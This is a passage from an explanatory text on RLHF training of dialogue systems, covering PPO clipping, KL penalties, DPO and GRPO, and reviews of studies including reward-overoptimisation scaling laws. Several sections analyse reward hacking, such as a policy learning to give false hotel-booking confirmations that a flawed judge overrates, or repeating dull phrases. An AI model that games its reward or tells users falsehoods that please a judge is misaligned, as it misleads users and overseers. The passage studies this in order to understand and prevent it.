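min[ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t],

where "clip" moves any value outside the given range to the nearest end of the range. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which is still common.

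Suppose the old policy gave "Tuesday" a probability of 0.10. Its advantage is negative, so the updates lower its probability. Once this falls below 0.08, the ratio is below 0.8 and lowering it further no longer improves the objective, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If "Monday" had a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.50 in another reply, it would stop contributing once its probability rose above 0.60.

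The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Updates for other replies change the same parameters and might raise the probability of "Tuesday" to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. Clipping alone would treat the ratio as 1.2 and leave no gradient to bring the probability back down. Taking the minimum selects the unclipped term, −2.33, over the clipped one, −2.15, so the gradient still lowers the probability. Clipping isn't a hard limit, because updates from other tokens can still move a token's ratio past the boundary through the shared parameters.

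Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot much worse than random. These were tiny networks learning from scratch, so the results are weak evidence of how much clipping helps a language model that can already write good replies.

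### Clipping does not replace the KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from its most recent version, and the limit resets with every batch. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the supervised model, which never changes. If a token's probability starts at 5% and grows by a fifth in each of ten batches, it reaches 31% without leaving the clipping range in any batch, but the KL penalty grows throughout.

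The term "trust region" can be confusing here. Researchers traditionally use it for a limit around the most recent policy, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the KL term, which penalises drift from the supervised model, "the trust region of RLHF". Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping and found that it did worse on the robotics tasks. They measured divergence from the most recent policy, so their result is not evidence against penalising drift from a supervised model.

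In many current systems, only the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves. Lambert points out that developers often take only one step per batch. The policy is then still identical to the one that wrote the replies, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. But Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models, used four rounds of updates per batch for its smaller models and one for its largest, to keep training stable.

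### The policy that the penalty leads to

The reward formula determines which policy would be best, however PPO gets there. For one history, write s(y) for the judge's score. The average reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [s(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible replies. Now define a new distribution,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the average reward cancels π₀ and leaves

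J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(score/β). This has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the reference model as the prior and the score as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues for this interpretation.

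An extra point of score therefore multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(1/β). This factor is 7.4 when β = 0.5, 148 when β = 0.2, and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. In the full hotel example, the false confirmation starts at 5% and scores one point more than the honest reply, so the formula gives the following results.

| β | Probability of the false confirmation | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
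|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 3.89 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 4.00 | 2.99 |

The penalty is outweighed so quickly because the divergence has a low maximum. A policy that always wrote the false confirmation would have a divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. At β = 0.1, the penalty would subtract 0.3 points of reward, while the score would rise by nearly a full point.

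Now suppose the judge is right. The usual reply, with a probability of 0.95 and a score of 3, tells the user that the hotel is full and names another one. The rare reply, with a probability of 0.05 and a score of 4, also confirms that the other hotel has a room for three from Monday. This reply is better, and the optimal policy would write it 28%, 89% or 99.9% of the time, as before. The formula contains only the reference model's probabilities and the judge's scores, so it gives the same result for a real improvement as for a mistake by the judge. Any β low enough for the policy to learn the better reply is also low enough for it to learn the false confirmation.

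The penalty offers some protection if the judge's mistakes are mostly on replies that the supervised model would almost never write, such as garbled text. Polite false confirmations may not be that rare.

Training doesn't reach the optimum, partly because PPO learns only from replies that the policy writes. If the false confirmation started at 1 in 10,000 replies, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would still give it 69% of the time, but the policy in training might never produce one for the judge to overrate. Even then, the policy can learn from thousands of other conversations to confirm bookings in general, and then do the same in this one.

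### What goes wrong in practice

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If developers convert scores from 1 to 5 into rewards from −1 to 1, a one-point gap becomes 0.5. With the same judge and β = 0.2, this conversion lowers the optimal probability of the false confirmation from 89% to 39%. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.05 with rewards from −1 to 1, and multiplied the reward by 1 − β. On their ten-point scale, a one-point advantage would raise a reply's probability from 5% to 78% at the optimum.

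Fixed penalties have the same problem. Huang and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to summaries that reached the length limit without ending. That would be a severe penalty on a scale of 1 to 5, but their reward models often gave finished summaries negative scores, and one summary by a supervised model in the paper has a score of −3.4. An unfinished summary could therefore get a higher reward than a poor finished one. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) avoids this by subtracting a penalty from the score of an overlong reply instead of replacing the score.

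Another option is to divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues tried it, an AI judge preferred the resulting summaries less often. The summaries were also shorter, which may explain part of the drop.

A reward model can produce extreme values, which developers may want to cap. But satisfaction scores run from 1 to 5, so a score outside that range is usually a misreading of the judge's answer. Capping it would turn the error into the highest or lowest possible score.

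Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This causes trouble if the judge gives almost everything a 3, as the human annotators of MultiWOZ did. When every score in a batch is the same, the advantages differ only because of the KL penalty and the value model's errors. Rescaling makes these differences as large as real differences in quality would be, so the policy takes a full-sized step that has nothing to do with satisfaction.

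The value model is least accurate at the start of training, when the policy is learning fastest. This is especially true when, as in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the value head starts from random numbers. Huang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that starting the value model from the reward model improves the first updates and reduces drift. Many implementations also clip the value model's updates. Lambert says there is still no established best practice for training a value model from a language model.

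**Mismatched probabilities.** For PPO's ratios to be accurate, a token's probability must change only when the policy does. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, also changes the probabilities, so Huang and colleagues turned it off. Large systems often generate replies with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Lambert describes a common correction that multiplies each token's loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at a value such as 2.

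A policy can settle on one safe phrase that the judge scores highly and use it everywhere. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every training run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because high values tended to accompany repetitive reward hacking. The caregiving agent's training included a small entropy bonus, which works against this repetition by rewarding variety in the policy's choice of tokens.

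*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found that runs with the same fixed β sometimes diverged from the original model by quite different amounts. Some of its experiments therefore used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. This controls the divergence, but a policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes while staying near the target.

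Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with their smallest model reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points of reward, but the reward model's scores had risen by more than that, so the total reward that PPO maximises still increased. But the summaries from these runs included strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and an AI judge preferred the summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

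Each new reply requires a call to the judge. The dialogue data that Lee and colleagues used for helpfulness has more than 40,000 training conversations, and they trained for eight passes. At one reply per conversation per pass, that is over 320,000 calls. If each call took a second, running them one after another would take nearly four days, though developers can run many at once. A judge that writes an explanation before scoring, like Hu and colleagues', uses more compute per call because it generates more text. Clipping helps by letting the policy learn several times from each scored reply.

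### REINFORCE, GRPO and DPO

Many developers now use simpler methods that leave out parts of PPO. These methods still train the policy towards whatever the judge rates highly, so none of them fixes a judge that overrates false confirmations.

| Method | What it drops from PPO | Where the advantage comes from |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Probability ratios and clipping; often the value model | Reward minus a baseline |
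| GRPO | The value model | Reward compared with other replies to the same history |
| DPO | Sampling, scoring and the value model during training | None; it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs |

REINFORCE is the oldest of them, dating from 1992. It takes one step per batch, using the loss

loss = −(R − b) log π(y | x),

where R is the reward and b is a baseline. The baseline can be an average of recent rewards or a value model's prediction. Lee and colleagues used REINFORCE with a value model, because they considered it simpler than PPO and still effective. A variant called RLOO has the policy write several replies to each history and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. PPO with one step per batch is already close to REINFORCE, so the choice between them matters less for language models than for robots that learn from scratch, as Lambert argues.

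GRPO also compares several replies to the same history. The advantage of reply i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and every token in the reply gets the same advantage. "Booked" would take exactly as much blame as "Tuesday". GRPO keeps the clipping and usually puts the KL penalty in the loss. It saves the memory of a value model but needs more judging.

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when scores barely vary. Suppose seven replies get a 3 and one gets a 4. The last reply's advantage would be just as large if the judge had given it 3.01, so a trivial preference, or noise in the judge's probabilities, can have as much influence as a real difference. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division for a related reason.

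GRPO is most popular for training models to reason, where a program can often check the answer. Lambert reports that many such systems are trained without a KL penalty. Developers should be wary of dropping the penalty for dialogue, because the judge that predicts satisfaction can give high scores to bad replies.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the loop. It uses the fact that, at the optimum, a reply's score is β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that history. The constant disappears when two replies are compared, so developers can put this expression into the reward-model loss and train the policy on preference pairs directly:

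loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. The judge labels the pairs once, before training, and only the policy and the reference model need to be in memory. The drawback is that these labels become stale, as a distilled reward model does. Huang and colleagues also found that the rewards implied by a DPO policy predicted human preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, across three model sizes. Trials in dialogue, which the next section covers, compare the resulting policies.

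In the example of the full hotel, a one-point gap corresponds to a judge that prefers the false confirmation 73% of the time. If the preference labels match that proportion, DPO has the same optimum as PPO, and the model gives the false confirmation 89% of the time at β = 0.2. But a judge that consistently scores the false confirmation higher will prefer it every time. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the model favours the false confirmation more strongly, so training pushes its probability towards 100%, no matter how large β is.

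## What reinforcement learning adds to supervised training alone

PPO trains the model to increase the judge's scores, so they should rise. The extra training is worthwhile only if people also prefer the new policy's replies to those of the supervised model it started from. In their booking experiment, Hu and colleagues compared the two models by how closely their replies matched reference replies, but asked people to rate only the one trained with PPO. Other researchers have collected human comparisons, but in conversations that have little to do with bookings.

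### The booking experiment

Hu and colleagues call their method User-Guided Response Optimization (UGRO). Their policy was the large version of Flan-T5, a language model Google had already trained to follow instructions. They trained it with supervised learning and then PPO on MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected version of the Cambridge conversations, and on Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), which has more than 20,000 conversations with a virtual assistant in 16 domains.

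Two measures of overlap, BLEU and ROUGE, supplied the main results. BLEU counts how many of the system's words and short phrases also occur in the reference replies:

BLEU = min(1, exp(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. The total length of the system's replies is c and that of the references is r, so the first factor lowers the score if the replies are too short. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Hu and colleagues report ROUGE as an F1 score, which falls if the reply leaves out words from the reference or adds words of its own.

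These measures are crude. Suppose the reference is "Your room is booked from Monday and the reference is X". A reply that changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" scores 70 out of 100 on BLEU and 91 on ROUGE-1. The reply "You are all set for Monday and X is your booking reference" is correct, but it scores 0 on BLEU and 52 on ROUGE-1. The BLEU score is 0 because no three words in a row match. Researchers pool the BLEU counts over a whole test set, so one zero has little effect on the result, but BLEU still doesn't distinguish a wrong day from a harmless change of wording.

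The table gives the scores for the two versions of Flan-T5 and for MTTOD and PPTOD, two earlier models for the same kind of dialogue.

| Model | BLEU, MultiWOZ | ROUGE-1, MultiWOZ | BLEU, SGD | ROUGE-1, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, supervised only | 19.2 | 30.0 | 19.8 | 42.2 |
| Flan-T5 after PPO | 34.3 | 38.5 | 24.6 | 44.0 |
| MTTOD | 21.0 | 36.9 | 5.7 | 23.8 |
| PPTOD | 19.2 | 37.8 | 9.7 | 27.3 |

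On MultiWOZ, PPO raised BLEU by 15 points, or 79%. Hu and colleagues credit the judge's feedback for the improvement.

### Why the overlap rose

This gain is puzzling because the reward doesn't depend on the reference replies. BLEU should rise when developers include it in the reward, but here the reward came only from ChatGPT's predicted satisfaction scores. The KL penalty keeps the policy near a model that learned from the references, which might preserve the overlap but doesn't explain an increase. If anything, a policy that learned to avoid the clerks' needless questions should match the references less often. In the train conversation mentioned earlier, for example, the trained policy states the place of departure and the day instead of asking for the place again.

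PPO may have raised the scores partly by making replies longer. On MultiWOZ, BLEU rose from 19.2 to 34.3. If PPO made the replies as long as the references and left the share of matching words and phrases unchanged, the supervised model's replies must have been about 63% as long as the references. Given that ROUGE-1 was 38.5 after PPO, it would then have been about 30 before, and the reported figure is 30.0. On SGD, the same calculation predicts a ROUGE-1 of 39.7 before PPO, but the reported figure is 42.2, so length explains the MultiWOZ result better.

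This is only a guess, because Hu and colleagues don't report reply lengths. If it's right, PPO taught the policy to write longer replies. That would be an improvement if the extra words supplied reference numbers that had been missing, but a doubtful one if they were just pleasantries.

How the model chose its words could also matter. If Hu and colleagues sampled the replies at random, PPO could have raised the overlap by shifting probability from odd phrasings to common ones. If they always took the most likely words, this effect would be much smaller.

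A separate problem is that BLEU scores on MultiWOZ are not comparable between papers. Most teams delexicalise the text before scoring, replacing names and numbers with placeholders, and *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success* (2021) counts five styles of doing this among 13 systems. Each team then calculates BLEU against its own version of the references.

Hu and colleagues copied the rivals' MultiWOZ BLEU scores from published papers, but calculated ROUGE themselves from the rivals' replies. Their model averages 31.7 across the three forms of ROUGE, and PPTOD averages 31.2. Their lead over the best rival is therefore 13 points on BLEU but only half a point on ROUGE, which they calculated for every model. Different references can't explain the jump from 19.2 to 34.3 between their own two models, though, unless they also processed those models' replies differently.

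The supervised model was also a weak starting point, judging by its ROUGE scores. It averaged 24.5 on MultiWOZ, while the five earlier systems in the comparison scored between 28.2 and 31.2. PPO may have fixed shortcomings that longer or better supervised training would also have fixed. Neither measure shows whether the bookings were right, and Hu and colleagues did not report how often the system completed the user's task.

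### How well the judge recognised satisfaction

Before using ChatGPT as the judge, Hu and colleagues tested it on the human satisfaction labels that Sun and colleagues had collected. With examples in the prompt, ChatGPT chose the same score as the annotators for 78.1% of MultiWOZ turns, fewer than it would have matched by always answering 3.

On the full set of labels, always answering 3 would be right 88.8% of the time. Hu and colleagues say they replicated Sun and colleagues' set-up, which uses every conversation as test data once, and they put the share of 3s at 90%. Always answering 3 should therefore be right about as often in their tests.

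Always predicting the most common score can give high accuracy, so researchers also calculate recall and F1 separately for each of the five scores and average them. This gives the rare scores as much weight as the common one. The table shows percentages for MultiWOZ. Hu and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the human labels.

| Judge | Accuracy | Average recall | Average F1 |
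|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 88.8 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 61.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 78.1 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| BERT trained on the labels | 85.4 | 26.9 | 27.1 |

Any judge that ignores the conversation gets an average recall of 20%, whether it always answers 3 or picks scores at random. ChatGPT was within a percentage point of that. It did somewhat better on SGD, averaging 26.6% without examples and 23.1% with them. The averages are noisy, since two of the five scores on MultiWOZ have only 18 turns in total.

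If the test labels had the same proportions as the full set, ChatGPT recognised just over two-thirds of the 3s without examples and nearly nine-tenths with them. The sum of its recall rates on the other four scores fell from about 28% to about 17%, so the examples mostly made ChatGPT answer 3 more often. Even if all of that 17% came from turns that people had rated 2, ChatGPT scored at most one in six of them correctly.

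A judge can fail this test and still be useful in PPO, because nearly all the labelled replies came from human clerks and were adequate, while PPO requires a judge that can tell a good reply from a bad one after the same dialogue history. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to this. It used GPT-4 to rewrite the last reply in each of 851 MultiWOZ conversations, turning a satisfying reply into a dissatisfying one or the reverse. Human annotators confirmed that 543 of the rewrites had the intended effect, and all but 19 of those made the reply worse.

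On the original replies, of which 811 were satisfying and 40 were not, a specialised classifier called ASAP had an F1 score of 72.1%, averaged over the two classes. Zephyr, a prompted language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 48.2%. But on the rewrites, Zephyr labelled about 89% correctly and ASAP only 4%, because ASAP still called nearly everything satisfying. When the researchers combined the two sets, Zephyr's F1 was 79.5% and ASAP's was 42.2%.

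Among pairs of replies to the same dialogue history where Zephyr labelled at least one reply correctly, it labelled both correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% for the best version of ASAP.

These results suggest that a prompted judge can steer a policy away from obvious failures, such as the repeated question. They are weaker evidence about ordinary replies, because GPT-4 was prompted to write bad ones and the annotators removed the unclear cases. A policy's own mistakes are probably harder to spot. Abolghasemi and colleagues also tested Zephyr and a version of Mistral, not ChatGPT, and asked the models only for "satisfied" or "dissatisfied".

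### Fifty replies per system

Hu and colleagues had five annotators rate 50 MultiWOZ replies from each of three systems on the 1 to 5 satisfaction scale. The model trained with PPO averaged 4.25, PPTOD 4.09 and MTTOD 4.07. On a 1 to 10 scale for fluency and coherence, the averages were 7.99, 7.87 and 7.89, in the same order.

Nobody rated the supervised-only version of Flan-T5, so the ratings can't show what PPO added. The three systems differ in their underlying models and supervised training as well as in their use of reinforcement learning.

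The differences are also small for a sample of this size. Hu and colleagues report no spread for the ratings, so any estimate of the uncertainty needs an assumption. If each reply's average rating varies around its system's mean with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the replies are independent, the standard error of the difference between two systems is 0.6 × √(2/50) = 0.12. The 0.16 advantage over PPTOD would then have a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.40, which includes zero.

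The interval would exclude zero only if the standard deviation were below about 0.41. If the annotators rated all three systems on the same 50 histories, a paired analysis could narrow the interval. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and independent replies, a study would need about 220 replies per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.16.

The annotators seem to have rated more generously than those who labelled the data. Sun and colleagues' raters gave MultiWOZ turns an average of 3.0 on the same criteria. All three systems scored a full point higher, and it is hard to believe that they all improved on human clerks by that much. Sun and colleagues also kept only conversations in which a classifier detected some negative emotion, which probably lowered their average. Ratings from different groups of annotators are therefore a poor way to compare systems.

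Many researchers avoid the problem by showing people two replies and asking which is better. The result is a win rate, and 50% means no preference. This also takes a lot of judgments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

independent comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
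|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

Fifty comparisons are enough only if people prefer one model about 70% of the time. Having five people judge the same pair of replies makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but it doesn't count as five comparisons because all five saw the same replies.

### Human comparisons in general dialogue

Lee and colleagues supply the missing comparison by having people evaluate a model before and after reinforcement learning. Their conversations, from a dataset that Anthropic published, are requests to a general assistant, so the model has no database to search or bookings to make. They used REINFORCE instead of PPO and started from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, already trained to follow instructions.

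People saw a conversation with replies from several models and ranked the replies from best to worst, without ties. The researchers then calculated how often each trained policy's reply ranked above the starting model's.

| Source of the reward in helpful dialogue | Win rate over the starting model | After correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human preferences | 64% | 61% |
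| Reward model trained on AI preferences | 63% | 61% |
| Direct scores from a judge | 66% | Not reported |

This is much better evidence than overlap with reference replies. Lee and colleagues collected rankings for about 2,000 sets of replies across all their experiments, with three raters for each set. If 300 sets went into one comparison, a win rate of 63% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. All three policies would be clearly better than the starting model, but the differences between their win rates of 63%, 64% and 66% would be too small to tell them apart. In a direct comparison of the two reward-model policies, people chose the one trained on AI feedback 52% of the time, which is also too close to 50% to show a clear preference.

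The tie between human and AI feedback is a little surprising, because the two reward models weren't equally accurate. On new pairs of helpful replies, the model trained on human preferences agreed with people 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on AI preferences 67.8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its effect on the policy. They also estimated that labelling one pair of summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with people, at 2023 prices.

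In a separate test, people judged 64% of the starting model's replies to provocative requests to be harmless, compared with 76% after training on human feedback and 88% after training on AI feedback. A model can be harmless by refusing to help, so this result doesn't show that users would be more satisfied.

Some features of the experiment probably helped reinforcement learning look good. The researchers picked four high-scoring versions from each training run, had another language model compare them with the starting model, and read about a dozen replies before choosing a version, rather than taking the one with the highest reward. This would have removed versions that had visibly gone wrong. They also tried another set of human preferences, from Stanford, and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI feedback after correcting for length.

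For a booking system, the result suggests that people can notice and like the effect of a judge's feedback on single replies, but it doesn't show that more bookings would succeed. The starting model also had no supervised training on good replies from this dataset, so the experiment compares reinforcement learning with no further training. It doesn't show what further supervised training would have done.

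### Twelve impressions of a chatbot

Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) had less success with PPO in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*. They wanted to improve the impression that an open-domain Japanese chatbot leaves over a whole conversation. Their data included 1,600 conversations of 32 turns each, in which people rated the system from 0 to 10 on 12 qualities, such as empathy, consistency, trustworthiness and whether they wanted to talk to it again.

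The first step was to find a good judge. On test conversations, scores from a prompted GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.18 to 0.41, depending on the quality being rated. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the ratings reached 0.76 to 0.89, and a trained 1.8-billion-parameter model fell in between. On this evidence, the trained 7B judge should have been an excellent source of rewards.

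The researchers then used the judge to train two Japanese chat models, Calm and Youri, separately for each of the 12 qualities, once with PPO and once with DPO, making 48 trained models in all. For DPO, each chat model wrote two replies to a conversation, and the judge's scores determined which was preferred. The table averages the results over the 12 qualities. A person rated naturalness on a scale where 4 means natural, 3 somewhat undesirable and 2 unnatural.

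| Model | Training | Judge's score (0 to 10) | Human rating of naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | None | 5.24 | 2.47 |
| Calm | PPO | 5.25 | 2.58 |
| Calm | DPO | 5.82 | 2.74 |
| Youri | None | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Youri | PPO | 5.04 | 1.80 |
| Youri | DPO | 5.49 | 2.04 |

PPO barely changed the satisfaction score it was supposed to raise. Its effect on naturalness depended on the model. Calm improved slightly on 9 of the 12 qualities, while Youri got worse on 10.

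Yoshida and colleagues also measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when the original model assigns the text a lower probability. PPO raised perplexity for all 12 versions of Calm, though only slightly, and for 11 of the 12 versions of Youri. The worst case was a version of Youri trained to make conversation easy, whose perplexity rose from 22 to 914. A rise that large almost certainly means broken text. Smaller rises are harder to interpret, because a fluent reply can still be one the original model would rarely produce.

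Yoshida and colleagues noticed that the judge also gave high scores to dull replies such as "Yes" and "I think it's good", which fit almost any conversation and show little empathy or personality. They think this is probably why PPO led the chat models towards such replies. People's ratings of whole conversations presumably depended partly on how natural the system sounded, so a judge trained on those ratings would give high scores to natural replies whatever quality it was supposed to be scoring.

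The average score hardly moved, so the dull replies are probably not a case of reward hacking, which would have raised it. More likely, the training didn't work well. PPO has many settings that can be chosen badly, and the experiment gives only one result for each combination of model and quality. The judge had also learned from 32-turn conversations with a different chatbot, while the policies trained on four-turn conversations about emotional situations, so its high correlations may not have held there.

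The human evaluation is too limited to settle much. One rater judged 100 items for each quality, so we can't tell whether another person would have agreed. The rater also ranked the three versions of each model by how strongly they showed the intended quality. DPO did best overall, and PPO ranked above the untrained model on all 12 qualities for Calm and 8 for Youri. Oddly, the rater saw improvements that the judge's scores did not show. Many of the differences are tiny, and the paper's "win" percentages include ties, so a reported 60% can mean equal numbers of wins and losses.

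The study is better evidence that PPO is difficult to use in practice than that DPO is the better method. It also doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning adds to supervised training, because its baselines were ordinary chat models with no supervised training on the new conversations. Lee and colleagues' experiment has the same gap.

### Better supervised data as an alternative

If a language model is good enough to judge replies, developers could instead ask it to write replies and train the policy to imitate them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this simpler method can account for most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback. Many public datasets at the time contained replies written by GPT-3.5, while the feedback came from the stronger GPT-4. A policy could therefore improve during the feedback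 stage because it was learning from GPT-4 for the first time.

To separate the two effects, they took single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and trained several versions of open models. One version was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's replies. Another was trained to imitate them on 10% of the instructions and then trained with DPO on the other 90%, with GPT-4 choosing between replies. A third was trained only to imitate GPT-4's replies. They tested each model on 805 other instructions, with GPT-4 judging how often its reply beat one from an older OpenAI model.

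Training with GPT-4's feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5 for every model except Llama 7B, which gained much less. But imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well as the feedback version in every case. When a model had first learned to imitate GPT-4 on 10% of the instructions, adding GPT-4's feedback on the rest gave little or no benefit over plain imitation. The pattern was the same with Anthropic's Claude as both teacher and judge.

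The feedback versions lost little by using only 10% of the imitation data. In a test with Llama 7B, supervised training on all the instructions was barely better than supervised training on a tenth of them. The evaluation also seemed to favour feedback, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem. A policy chooses among 100 actions, ranked by their true reward. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile, and the untrained student picks actions around the 40th. Training the student to imitate the teacher takes it to about the 80th percentile. Training it on preferences between its own actions also improves it, but leaves it well below the teacher, because its samples contain hardly any of the best actions. This follows from the formula for the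 optimal policy, in which an action gains little probability if the reference model gives it a probability close to zero. A smaller β would push the student further, but would also lead it to exploit errors in the learned reward.

The toy example also shows when training on feedback should outperform imitation. If the student sometimes produces actions better than the teacher's typical ones, a judge can identify them and training can make them common. Imitation can't do this, because it copies the teacher's average choices along with its best.

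A further experiment suggests that the model being trained matters as well as the replies it learns from. After DPO on preferences between its own replies, Llama 7B had a win rate of 45.0%, compared with 47.6% when Mistral 7B had helped to produce the replies. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the data changed each model's win rate by only 2.6 points, so poor samples can't fully explain Llama's small gain from feedback.

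Sharma and colleagues give some good reasons not to apply the conclusion everywhere. They don't extend it to human feedback, where reinforcement learning has well-documented benefits. People find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an excellent one, so their preferences can contain information that their own writing lacks. For a language model, writing a reply may take less compute than comparing two, because it has to read both to compare them. Sharma and colleagues also say that AI feedback could still be effective if the replies being compared are varied enough and the judge's preferences are accurate.

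No people rated the replies, so if GPT-4 favours text that resembles its own, the evaluation would have overrated the models that imitated it. The experiments also used DPO on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in PPO the policy writes new replies after each update. The policy can therefore move towards good replies in stages, and the judge can score replies that the initial model would almost never have written. That could make PPO less dependent on the student's starting point than the toy example suggests.

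The stronger-teacher explanation doesn't fit one of Lee and colleagues' results. In helpful dialogue, the judge that gave direct scores was the same model, with the same parameters, as the policy at the start of training. Training the policy to imitate the judge's typical replies would therefore have changed it little. Yet people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A model can apparently identify some good replies that it doesn't reliably write. The 66% is not corrected for length, but in a similar experiment on summaries, the correction lowered the win rate from 74% to 65%.

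The explanation better fits Lee and colleagues' other result, the 63% win rate. There the judge was the largest PaLM 2 model and the policy was the smallest, so supervised training on the large model's replies might have done just as well, though they did not try it.

The imitation method is harder to apply to bookings. Hu and colleagues used ChatGPT as a judge partly because general language models had performed badly as booking clerks in earlier tests, with low scores for both BLEU and task success. A teacher model without access to the hotel database can't write a correct confirmation. But developers could improve the supervised data in other ways. They could have the judge score the human clerks' replies and leave out the repeated questions, or have the supervised model write several replies to each history and fine-tune it on the ones that score highest. Both methods would use the same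 judge as PPO without needing a value model or clipping. If PPO then won a blind comparison against the resulting model, the judge alone couldn't explain the advantage, which would most likely come from scoring new replies as the policy changed.

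## How much optimisation a learned reward model can bear

Reinforcement learning can improve replies, but an imperfect score stops being a useful guide if training optimises it too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a range of KL penalties and had people judge the results. As the policies moved further from the reference model, the summaries at first got better and then got worse. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

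Tracing this curve precisely would take a great many human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used another model in place of the people.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to written instructions, always marking the reply it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold-standard model to measure whether the policy's replies had improved. All the models were versions of GPT-3.

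They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and a program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the replies it keeps have a different distribution from the policy's usual ones. The KL divergence between the two is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

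One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten replies, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge". Among 100, it gave its highest score to a description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between these two replies, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000 replies, the top-scoring answer was a pothole, which had a gold reward of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and a smooth curve appears only in averages over many prompts.

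### The two laws and the peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. A high a means the gold reward rises quickly at first, and a high b means the proxy's errors soon outweigh the improvement. The gain is relative to the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold reward.

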